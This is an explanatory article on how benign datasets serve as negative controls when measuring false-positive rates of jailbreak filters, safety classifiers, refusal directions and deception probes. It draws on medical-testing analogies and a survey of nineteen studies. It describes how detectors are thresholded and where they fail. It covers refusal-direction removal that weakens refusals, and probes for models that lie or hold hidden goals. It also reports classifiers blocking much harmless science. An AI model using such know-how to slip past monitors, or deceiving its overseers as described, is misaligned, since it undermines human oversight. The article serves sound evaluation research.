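# Borrowed datasets as negative controls in AI safety evaluation

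## Benign datasets, thresholds and false-positive rates

Safeguards for large language models include filters that screen prompts for jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model produce something it would otherwise refuse), monitors that check the model's behaviour for signs of deception, and the model's own refusals. Any of these can miss real harm or be triggered by something harmless. To measure how often harmless cases trigger them, researchers need a collection of harmless examples, on which every alarm or refusal counts as an error. Such a collection is a negative control, meaning a set of cases in which researchers presume that what they are testing for is absent.

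To measure a system's false-positive rate, researchers usually borrow a dataset of harmless examples made for another purpose and report the share that the system flags. The rate depends on the dataset as well as the system, and swapping one harmless dataset for another can change it severalfold.

The borrowed datasets are of five kinds. An instruction set pairs written tasks, such as "summarise this passage", with good answers, and developers use it to train models to follow requests. A question-answering corpus contains questions and reference answers, often with a text that contains the answers. A chat log records what real people typed to a working chatbot. An academic benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions, for scoring and comparing models. A hard-benign set contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in wording, topic or form, such as a question about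 how to kill a frozen computer program.

### From a score to an alarm

A detector gives each prompt, answer or action a numerical score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A common way to set the threshold is to choose a tolerable rate of false alarms, run the detector on benign examples, and place the threshold so that this share of their scores lies above it. With a target of 5% and 200 benign prompts, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score.

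The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Medical writers call the TPR "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for one minus the FPR.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several jailbreak detectors. One of them, MTK, compares a language model's internal response to a prompt with its responses to a bank of known benign and malicious prompts. The counts below, calculated from their published rates, are for MTK on Llama-2, an open chat model from Meta. The attacks, from a family called SAA, put a harmful request into a template and add a suffix. The benign prompts come from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. The researchers had set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 5%.

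| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA attack prompts | 57 | 443 | 500 | TPR = 11.4% |
| Benign ToxicChat prompts | 27 | 473 | 500 | FPR = 5.4% |

Researchers often summarise a detector with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The AUROC equals the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

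The AUROC for the prompts in the table was high, at 0.942, although MTK caught only about one attack in nine. This was because the attack scores sat in a narrow band just below the threshold but above the scores of more than nine in ten benign prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues lowered the threshold until the FPR reached 7.6%, MTK flagged every SAA prompt, adding 443 detections and 11 false alarms. A small error in the threshold, which is set using benign examples, can therefore determine whether a detector works.

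An FPR belongs to a detector, a threshold and a population together. Write s(x) for the score of a prompt x, and τ for the threshold. The FPR is then the probability that s(x) > τ when x comes from some benign population B. Change B and the probability changes, although nobody has touched the detector or τ. In the same experiments, a threshold set for 5% on Dolly, a curated instruction set, gave MTK an FPR close to 5% on other Dolly prompts. On the benign ToxicChat prompts the same threshold gave 23.6%, and on WildChat, a chat log, 20.0%. A paper that quoted only the first of these figures would be accurate about Dolly. (How many of the alarms are false is a further matter, which also depends on how common attacks are.)

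### What makes a negative control valid

Negative controls come from laboratory science. An experimenter repeats the procedure with the key ingredient missing or neutralised, or measures an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. If a signal still appears, something other than the ingredient or treatment produced it.

Epidemiologists adapted the check because they mostly cannot run experiments on the people they study. Suppose a study finds that people who take a certain drug have fewer heart attacks. The researchers can repeat the analysis with injuries from car accidents as the outcome. If the drug's users have fewer of these injuries too, they were probably more careful or better off to begin with, and the heart attack result is suspect.

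Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set out two conditions for a valid negative control, taken from earlier work by Lipsitch and colleagues. First, there must be no causal link between the control and the exposure or outcome under study. If a drug study uses car accidents as a control outcome, for example, the drug must have no effect on car accidents. Second, the control must share the "bias structure" of the main comparison, so that anything that could produce a spurious result in the main comparison could also produce one in the control. Under this framework, a variable that fails the second condition is not a negative control, even if it looks harmless.

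To serve as a negative control, a benign dataset must contain only harmless examples, and they must match the harmful ones in everything except the harm, including length, language, subject and formatting. If every attack in a study is a long piece of role-play and every benign example is a one-line trivia question, a detector that responds only to length will get a perfect result. Borrowed datasets are prone to this kind of mismatch because researchers tend to pick them for being harmless.

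A single benign dataset will seldom resemble both the attacks and users' ordinary prompts. One that closely resembles the attacks can show whether a detector responds to harm or to something that merely accompanies it. But most people's prompts look nothing like attacks, so such a dataset cannot give the false-alarm rate in ordinary use. Estimating that rate requires examples that resemble the target population, meaning the real inputs to which the rate is meant to apply.

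Bots and colleagues also describe a looser approach from epidemiology, a framework by Schuemie and colleagues. Researchers use many controls (37 in one of the original examples, 67 in the other) instead of checking each one for a shared bias structure, and estimate the distribution of the systematic error from the spread of the results. The nearest equivalent for a detector would be to run it on many benign datasets and see how much the FPR varies. This helps only if the datasets differ in ways that affect the FPR, because ten trivia datasets would give similar results.

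A clean result on one control also doesn't prove much. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* points out that opposing biases can cancel and leave a null result, and that a spurious association may come from measurement error rather than the confounding the researchers were looking for. Something similar could happen with exam questions. Their technical vocabulary might raise a detector's scores while their short, tidy format lowers them, and the false-positive rate would look fine until users typed long technical prompts.

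### Spectrum bias in medical testing

Medical researchers had the same trouble with diagnostic tests. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of investigations to find out why so many tests had proved worthless after a promising start. They found two main faults. Studies had drawn their patients, with and without the disease, from too narrow a range, which could inflate both sensitivity and specificity. Also, the people who interpreted the test and the people who established the diagnosis had not always worked independently. A fault like the second arises when a benign dataset's "harmless" labels come from an automatic filter, especially if the filter works much like the detector being tested.

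Feinstein and Horwitz (1988), in *Choosing Cases and Controls*, discuss carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a marker that doctors had found to be raised in patients with colon cancer. CEA was widely used as a diagnostic test until its many false results showed that it was of little help in telling colon cancer from other diseases. They argue that testing healthy volunteers can show that a marker is absent in health, but cannot separate the effect of the disease from that of debility, treatment or some other illness. For colon cancer, they suggest controls with a non-cancerous disease of the colon or a cancer elsewhere in the body. A jailbreak study could include equivalents of both, using harmless questions on the same dangerous subject and harmless requests inside the same elaborate templates.

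Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that few markers are specific to one disease, so conditions similar to the target also trigger them. B type natriuretic peptide, for instance, helps doctors diagnose heart failure but may also rise in kidney failure. Errors concentrate among people whose true values lie near the cut-off, and populations differ in how many such people they contain. In a hypothetical example, they compare two evaluations of one test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms. Specificity is 97% with controls from an orthopaedic clinic but 92% in a cross-section of the general population, so the false-positive rate rises from 3% to 8%. They prefer the term "spectrum effect" to "spectrum bias" because this variation is a normal property of tests.

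The size of this effect in practice is less certain than the textbook account suggests. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, analysed 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had ratios 4.9 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical cohorts, which is the direction the mechanism predicts. If the whole difference came from the controls, a true FPR of 10% would show up as about 2%. But only five studies had this design, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the size of the effect is close to unknown and the result is compatible with no inflation at all.

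Recent trials of Galleri, a blood test for many cancers at once, found a higher false-positive rate among people with symptoms than in screening. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports a specificity of 99.64% in people aged 50 or over with no suspicion of cancer, and *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* reports 99.50% to 99.60% in a British screening trial. These figures correspond to false-positive rates of roughly 0.4% to 0.5%. In the SYMPLIFY study of people whose doctors had referred them for cancer investigation because of symptoms, specificity was 98.4%, a false-positive rate of 1.6%.

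Some of that gap came from incorrect labels. In *Diagnostic Implications of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Testing*, Jackson, Virdee and colleagues (2026) followed the SYMPLIFY participants through cancer registries for two years. They found cancer diagnoses for 28 of the 79 apparent false positives and 113 of the 5,014 apparent true negatives. Removing these people from the cancer-free set leaves 51 false positives among 4,952 people, or about 1.0%. This is still two to three times the screening figure, but the comparison is rough because some of the cancers may have begun after the blood test, and the trials may have used different versions of it.

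Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, discuss studies that recruit cases and controls separately, through two "gates". A safety study that takes its attacks from one collection and its harmless prompts from another has this design. Rutjes et al. accept that the contrast between cases and healthy controls can be useful early on. In a safety study, if a detector cannot distinguish jailbreaks from trivia, its developers can drop it without further testing. For an overall evaluation, Rutjes et al. want the two-gate study to imitate as closely as possible one that recruits everybody from the same population.

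### The jobs of a benign set

Benign examples can enter a study at four points, and the damage from a poor choice depends on which point it is. One is the training or reference data, which shape the scores themselves. MTK's bank holds 1,600 prompts, half of them benign: 300 each from the instruction sets Dolly and Alpaca, and 200 from OR-Bench, a hard-benign set. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious prompts with ones shaped like SAA attacks, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%.

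Calibration sets the threshold without changing the scores. Researchers choose the threshold to meet a target FPR, the nominal FPR. They then test the detector on other benign data to measure the realised FPR. The test examples must be separate because the detector meets the target on the calibration set by construction. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on 200 Dolly prompts or on about 1,000 prompts from real users, and tested on 500 further prompts from each of ToxicChat and WildChat.

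OR-Bench fills the remaining role, stress-testing, with prompts chosen to provoke false alarms. The resulting false-positive rate describes performance on difficult cases and does not estimate the rate that ordinary users would encounter.

Using one source for several of these purposes causes problems. For MTK, Dolly supplied both the calibration prompts and part of the reference bank. Even after the researchers removed every duplicate, Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which lowered the threshold and caused more false alarms on real traffic. OR-Bench was also in both the reference bank and the stress test, so a low FPR on it would be weak evidence about difficult prompts from other sources.

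## Deciding which users the false-positive rate should describe

Before choosing a benign set, researchers have to decide whose false alarms to count. For a filter on a public chatbot, the target population might be everyone who uses it, only those who ask about chemistry, or the staff of one hospital.

The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in the groups that make up the population. Divide the harmless traffic into groups that do not overlap, and write w_g for the share that comes from group g and FPR_g for the false-positive rate within it. Then

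FPR = Σ w_g × FPR_g

where the sum runs over all the groups and the shares add up to 1. A group with a small share can have a terrible rate and hardly move the total. Every borrowed dataset also comes with shares of its own. A benchmark of exam questions is 100% exam questions, and a chat log has whatever mix of people happened to use that chatbot, so a rate measured on either is an average with somebody else's weights.

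### One chemistry filter on four benign sets

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured one of its filters both on its own users' traffic and on borrowed datasets. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the filter, a pair of language models that screen a chatbot's conversations. One classifier reads what the user types, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as it is produced and can cut it off partway. The researchers trained both on synthetic examples that another language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is forbidden and what is allowed.

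The relevant version dealt only with chemical weapons. Its constitution forbade help with acquiring, making or weaponising the most tightly controlled agents, but allowed topics such as high-school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of fireworks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

To find out how this affected ordinary users, Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. They also used chemistry questions from two academic benchmarks. MMLU is a broad collection of multiple-choice exam questions, from school subjects to professional ones. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Finally, they tested 1,000 chemistry queries from WildChat, a log of real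 people's conversations with ChatGPT.

| Benign set | Contents | Flagged or additionally refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Random conversations | 0.38% |
| MMLU, chemistry | School and college exam questions | 1.50% |
| WildChat, chemistry | Real users' chemistry queries | 3.4% |
| GPQA, chemistry | Graduate-level exam questions | 26.05% |

The highest rate is nearly 70 times the lowest, even though both are for the same system with the same pair of thresholds. The rates measure different things. The Claude.ai figure is an estimate of how much more often a typical conversation on that site would end in a refusal with the classifiers in place. The MMLU figure shows that the classifiers rarely flag textbook chemistry, and the GPQA figure shows that they have trouble distinguishing graduate chemistry from weapons chemistry. As with medical tests, errors are more common near the cut-off,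 and graduate chemistry is closer to it than textbook chemistry.

The 26.05% rate comes from exam questions, so it should not be taken as the rate for working chemists. Their prompts might trigger the classifiers more often (if they ask about suppliers and purification, for example) or less often. The WildChat subset is closer to what real chemistry users ask, but it probably contains a good deal of homework. Claude 3.5 Sonnet selected the conversations, and it was instructed to check whether somebody was requesting chemistry information, but not whether the request was harmless. Claude itself refused 3.6% of these queries, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

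The Claude.ai increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is only 19 conversations, and Anthropic reported that it was not statistically significant. The true increase is probably still above zero, because classifiers placed on top of a model can add refusals but can rarely remove them. If all 19 were extra blocks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23% to 0.59%. The figure is also a refusal rate for all traffic rather than an FPR, since a random sample of conversations may include a few that deserved to be blocked.

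### How the thresholds favoured ordinary traffic

Part of the explanation for the spread lies in the calibration. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within three limits:

- On multi-turn WildChat conversations, the guarded system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more than the unguarded model.
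- On single-turn WildChat queries, its FPR could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, the hard-benign set, it could refuse at most 5 points more than the unguarded model.

WildChat is a reasonable stand-in for Claude.ai, since both consist of people talking to a general-purpose chatbot, and the increase on Claude.ai was a little below the 0.5-point limit. The search had no limit for advanced chemistry, and it found a pair of thresholds that blocked a quarter of graduate-level questions. A fourth limit of, say, 5% on GPQA chemistry would have forced the thresholds up and let more jailbreaks through. Whoever picks the benign datasets for calibration is therefore also deciding which users the filter may inconvenience.

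Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers of different sizes at the same robustness and found that larger ones generally flagged fewer of the MMLU and GPQA questions. They take this to mean that the rate on GPQA is high mostly because the classifiers don't understand chemistry well enough, and that better models will. They may well be right, but they made the comparison at a robustness of 20%, far below what the finished system achieved on jailbreaks, and the trend could be weaker at thresholds strict enough to be useful. Larger classifiers also cost more to run on every conversation.

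The same paper reports a much higher refusal rate, about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, for a prototype with a broader constitution. This constitution covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the prototype's thresholds prioritized robustness. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype for money, and in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of them found a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions. They did not attack the chemistry system or an improved version for the broader constitution, which refused about 1.74% of traffic. Quoting the thousands of hours of attacks alongside the 0.38% would therefore combine robustness evidence from one system with the refusal rate of another.

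### How an average hides a small group

Suppose that 1% of a service's harmless traffic consists of questions like GPQA's chemistry, which the classifiers flag at 26.05%, and that they flag the remaining 99% at 0.38%. The mixture formula gives

0.01 × 26.05% + 0.99 × 0.38% ≈ 0.26% + 0.38% ≈ 0.64%

The total still looks low, but about two fifths of the false alarms fall on 1% of the traffic. A company could truthfully advertise a rate of 0.64% even though one in four of a chemist's questions failed. If it sold the same system to a chemistry department where half of the prompts were of this kind, the overall rate would be 13.2%.

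The formula also gives the largest share of traffic that a type of query could make up. If the true rate on Claude.ai is 0.38%, questions that the classifiers flag 26.05% of the time can make up at most about 1.5% of the traffic there, because at that share they would account for every flag. For queries like those in the WildChat chemistry subset, which has a rate of 3.4%, the limit is about 11%. These limits are loose, but a developer can compare them with what it knows about its users to check whether two published rates are compatible.

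A random sample of all traffic is a poor way to measure the false-positive rate for a small group. If specialists account for 0.1% of conversations, a sample of 5,000 contains about five of theirs. A filter that blocked 45% of specialists' conversations would still block none of those five about one time in twenty. Researchers who care about such a group have to sample it separately, and can then combine the group rates by weighting each by the group's share of the target population.

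### Rates from production

By the end of 2025, Anthropic had a system that needed less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage filter. A probe trained on the internal activations of the model it protects scores every exchange, using almost no extra compute. If the score is high enough, a separate language model also examines the exchange, and the final decision depends on a weighted combination of the two scores. The researchers tested the filter on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on December 1, 2025, in a "shadow deployment", which scores real traffic without acting on the results.

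The full system flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe had sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared roughly 99 in every 100 of those alarms. The probe's alarms add to the computing bill, but only the 0.05% flagged at the end would affect users. Anyone reporting a false-positive rate for such a system has to specify whether an alarm means a flag from the probe or from the full system.

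Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the 0.05% as a refusal rate on "harmless queries" and as an 87% drop from the original system. The paper defines the figure as the proportion of all queries refused, so "harmless" is a presumption. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the old 0.38%. But the old figure was the increase in refusals that a chemistry-only filter caused in a sample of conversations, while the new one is the share of queries flagged by a filter for a later model, with different traffic and thresholds.

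A better comparison is with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older two-classifier design, which refused 0.073% of traffic in its first week in production. The new system's rate is about a third lower. Two intermediate designs had even lower rates, 0.038% and 0.036%, but attackers found more serious weaknesses in them per thousand attempts. Most of the drop from 0.38% therefore seems to have little to do with the new architecture, and higher thresholds are a likely cause.

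These production figures also provide a rare check on a borrowed dataset. Cunningham and colleagues had set the thresholds of the older design and the first intermediate one so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In production they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, so WildChat overestimated their refusal rates by factors of 1.4 and 2.6. That is fairly good for a target population of all Claude users, and the error is on the cautious side.

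The false-positive rate on WildChat is less helpful for scientists. When the researchers compared the probe with two fine-tuned classifiers, all set to a 0.1% false-positive rate on WildChat, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often. They do not give the size of the difference. In the mixture formula, the detectors had the same weighted sum made up of different terms, so researchers who tested only on WildChat would have concluded that the detectors were equally inconvenient.

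The rate can also change depending on whether it is counted per conversation or per query. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues counted queries. At 0.05% per query, a conversation of 20 queries has up to a 1% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower if false alarms cluster in a few conversations. They probably do, because a person who asks one question about toxicology tends to ask several.

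### When a filter blocks a whole subject on purpose

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When the classifiers flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 would hand over most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Both can be true if few sessions involve those subjects.

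Evaluators who ran the model on standard benchmarks triggered the classifiers far more often than the average user did. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their experiences. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, found that Opus 4.8 had taken over on roughly 8% of tasks in its main index. The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. Vals AI, another tester, found that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and somewhat more if Opus 4.8 got some of them wrong. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the refusals mainly affected GPQA, two broader academic benchmarks (MMLU Pro and MMMU)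 and a test of command-line work. Benchmarks like these contain a lot of hard science because it separates strong models from weak ones, so they are a poor sample of what people ask.

The subject mix matters just as much inside a single benchmark. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, put 120 MMLU questions to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from answering 43 of them, or 36%. It answered all 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, but the classifiers blocked all 15 in high-school biology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. Fifteen questions per subject is very few, but the overall rate clearly depends on the choice of subjects. For biology, chemistry and medicine alone, it would be 71%.

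It is debatable whether all of these blocks were errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, this excludes a blocked question about giraffes and natural selection, because Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block almost all biology at launch. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the launch settings as a trade-off that would produce many false positives, and distinguishes material the classifier is meant to catch from a safety margin of very likely benign requests that it blocks anyway.

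Under that scheme, blocking a student in the safety margin counts as a false positive, but blocking a virologist working on a vaccine does not, even though the virologist's purpose is just as harmless. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are "dual-use" subjects, useful for medicine and for weapons, and Anthropic means to block them. Anyone measuring the false-positive rate therefore has to decide whether "benign" means that the person intends no harm or that the request falls outside the policy. That definition determines whether dual-use researchers belong in the benign set.

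The update that Anthropic announced in August 2026 cut biology-related handovers by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and educational questions, but professional biology research stayed blocked. The reduction is an average over biology users, and little changed for some of them. People doing routine coding and debugging had already lost out when Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 after a suspension, with a new cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic acknowledged would flag their benign requests more often. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version still routes many biology and cybersecurity queries to less capable models.

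The software through which people use a model can also affect how often it refuses. LatchBio, a company that makes tools for biological data, tested Fable 5.1 on several benchmarks using two harnesses, the programs that let a model run commands and work through a task. On one benchmark, SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness and 16.8% in Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after four commands, so a test using only benign opening prompts would have missed them. For a model used as an agent, the description of the target population has to include the tools people use and the length of their tasks as well as their questions.

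### How many alarms are correct

Knowing the right FPR for the right population is still not enough to tell how many alarms are false. That also depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. Write π for the base rate. The share of alarms that are correct, which statisticians call the precision or positive predictive value, is

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

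Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and a detector catches 90% of harmful requests. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the detector catches 90 of them. The false alarms all come from the 999,900 harmless requests.

| FPR | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15.3% |

With an FPR of 1%, which would look good in most papers, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% raises that to about one in twelve. For half of the alarms to be correct, the FPR would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless requests. A benign set of 500 prompts is too small to confirm a rate anywhere near that low.

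Test collections hide this problem because attacks usually make up a far larger share of them than of real traffic. On 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, the detector in the first row of the table, with a 90% TPR and a 1% FPR, would raise 450 correct alarms and 5 false ones, for a precision of 99%.

The base rate can also vary between groups. In the earlier hypothetical service, 1% of the traffic is advanced chemistry. If all the harmful requests are in that 1%, then one in 100 of the group's requests is harmful. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 26.05%, about 3.4% of the group's alarms are correct. Every alarm elsewhere on the service is false, so the group with the highest false-positive rate would also produce all the correct alarms.

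Flag rates measured in production can also include correct alarms, which makes them higher than the true FPR. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the filter caught 90% of harmful queries, correct alarms would make up 0.009% of traffic. That would be nearly a fifth of the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, and the true FPR would be about 0.04%. The same correction to the older chemistry system's 0.38% would be too small to notice. Developers can less safely assume that everything a filter flags in ordinary traffic is harmless when its flag rate is low.

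## Choosing a source: what refusal, monitoring and detector studies borrow

Anthropic can measure a filter on its own users' conversations, but most researchers have no such data and must find harmless examples elsewhere. Nineteen papers from 2025 and 2026 show what they tend to pick. Seven come from an initial list of relevant studies and twelve from five keyword searches of preprints. Every search included the word "Alpaca", so the sample overrepresents that instruction set, and its counts don't represent the field as a whole.

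### Refusal studies

Three of the papers study how models refuse. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, the activations. Researchers average these over a set of harmful prompts and over a set of harmless ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1:

r = (mean_harmful − mean_harmless) / ‖mean_harmful − mean_harmless‖

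They call r a "refusal direction". Adding it to the activations should make the model refuse more, and removing it should make the model refuse less.

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes the refusal direction r from 450 prompts in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and 450 in Alpaca, following an earlier method by Arditi and colleagues. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) uses 100 Alpaca instructions and 100 harmful ones that the model refused, drawn from four collections. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses Alpaca and AdvBench for a sanity check that adding and removing the direction changes how often the model refuses.

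When the harmless prompts help define r, r also includes any other average difference between them and the harmful ones. Alpaca is a reasonable choice in that both it and AdvBench consist mostly of short commands, so differences in form largely cancel out, but differences in subject matter remain. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a study of how to make refusals more helpful, avoids this problem by using no benign set for its refusal direction. It compares harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, so both sides contain harmful content. One drawback is that the harmful prompts a model answers are probably milder or vaguer than the ones it refuses.

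### Attack detection

Twelve of the papers test detectors of jailbreaks or prompt injections. A prompt injection is text placed in an email, web page or other material and meant to instruct the AI system that reads it.

Several of these papers use familiar public datasets. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, took their benign prompts from two instruction sets, Alpaca and Dolly, and two question-answering corpora, SimpleQA and Natural Questions. They followed the set-up of earlier studies to re-examine those studies' conclusions. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced MTK, describes the prompts for its reference bank as "readily available from public datasets". Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets, including five entirely benign ones with about 41,000 examples, from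 Dolly questions to company emails. Fomin needed this variety to train on all the datasets but one and test on the one left out.

Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested whether their jailbreak detector would interfere with ordinary work. They trained it partly on Alpaca and tested it on three academic benchmarks covering school science, mathematics and short programming problems. They added XSTest, a hard-benign set, because the academic questions contain nothing that sounds dangerous. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, drew on Alpaca, Dolly, two other public collections and their own templates, and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the prompts. Paraphrasing removes some of the wording that reveals a prompt's source, but it may give every prompt the same model's style.

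Other researchers started from the text the detector would have to read. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, argues that a detector guarding an AI agent mostly sees records, lists and confirmations returned by software tools, which look nothing like the text in most benchmarks. Liu therefore used AgentDojo and τ-bench, two test environments in which agents do office work or customer service. Both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and recorded the outputs, such as a message confirming a password change. Nobody had planted an attack, so every output was free of injections.

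This is a much closer match than Alpaca, but it is still borrowed. The tasks are invented, and an agent that makes only correct calls will run into fewer error messages and dead ends than a real agent would.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest in attacking an email assistant, had set its defences' thresholds partly on short synthetic emails. To test whether the thresholds would hold on more realistic office email, it used 1,000 messages from the Enron corpus, the emails of a bankrupt energy company. These were longer and messier, with forwarded threads, signatures and quoted replies. They also contained ordinary instructions such as "please send the report", which a defence could mistake for injections because injections are instructions too.

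Two papers take benign prompts from collections that also contain attacks. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) tests on 100 benign and 100 jailbreak prompts from one such collection, because the jailbreaks in the paper's training data came from the same source. *CourtGuard* (2025) uses a mixed benchmark from the company Qualifire, along with NotInject, a hard-benign set whose prompts contain words typical of injections.

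The remaining two studies did not borrow ready-made benign prompts. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, merged five existing benchmarks, removed near-duplicates, and paired each of the 417 remaining harmful prompts with a benign one on the same topic. They say this allows a faithful assessment of the false-positive rate for normal behaviour. The pairing controls for topic better than Alpaca could, but the resulting rate applies to harmless questions on dangerous subjects, not to ordinary use. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, had language models write examples that broke a specific safety rule, then rewrite them to comply with the rule while keeping the topic. They wanted to see whether filters could tell harmful intent from a sensitive subject.

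### Monitoring

The four monitoring papers need two kinds of negative control: harmless requests to test a monitor of users, and honest answers to test a monitor of the model's own honesty.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes to detect when users ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. As Google employees, they could use real traffic, with personal information removed, as benign data. They also borrowed material for training Gemini, capability tests, and synthetic prompts "curated for unrelated purposes". Cybersecurity experts separately chose and labelled harmless requests that resembled attacks.

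The researchers also split the ordinary traffic so that the test data would differ from the training data. They took training prompts from one Google product and test prompts from another, and they chose thresholds using prompts unrelated to coding before running the final test only on coding prompts. Because most available prompts were short, they built long ones by attaching entire public code repositories to coding requests. These averaged more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). None of the instruction sets in these studies could have been used to test prompts of that length.

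*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests deception probes on ten existing datasets in which a model sometimes lies and sometimes answers honestly, with the honest answers as negative controls. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares lies by models trained to have a hidden goal with honest answers from such models to control questions. *AgentDecept* (2026) sets its probes' thresholds on "neutral turns" from agents' transcripts. In these studies, the benign cases come from the same kind of model and task as the deceptive ones, which is harder to arrange when attacks come from one collection and harmless prompts from another.

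### The nineteen choices

In the table, "reference" includes training data, and numbers in brackets count benign examples only.

| Field | Study | Benign sources by job | Why they count as harmless or honest | Reason or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | Reference: Alpaca (450) | Presumed from source | Follows an earlier method |
| Refusal | *Beyond a Single Direction* | Reference: Alpaca (100) | Presumed from source | Contrast with refused prompts |
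| Refusal | *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* | Test: Alpaca | Presumed from source | Sanity check |
| Attacks | Wang and colleagues | Reference and test: Alpaca, Dolly, SimpleQA, Natural Questions. Stress test: XSTest | Presumed from source | Follows earlier studies |
| Attacks | *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* | Reference: mixed bank (800). Calibration: Dolly (200). Test: Dolly (500). Stress test: OR-Bench (500) | Presumed from source | Readily available |
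| Attacks | Tehabsim and colleagues | Reference: MTK's bank (800). Calibration: Dolly (200), ToxicChat (about 1,000), WildChat (1,000). Test: Dolly, ToxicChat (500), WildChat (500). Stress test: OR-Bench | Partly presumed from source | Compare curated prompts with real users' |
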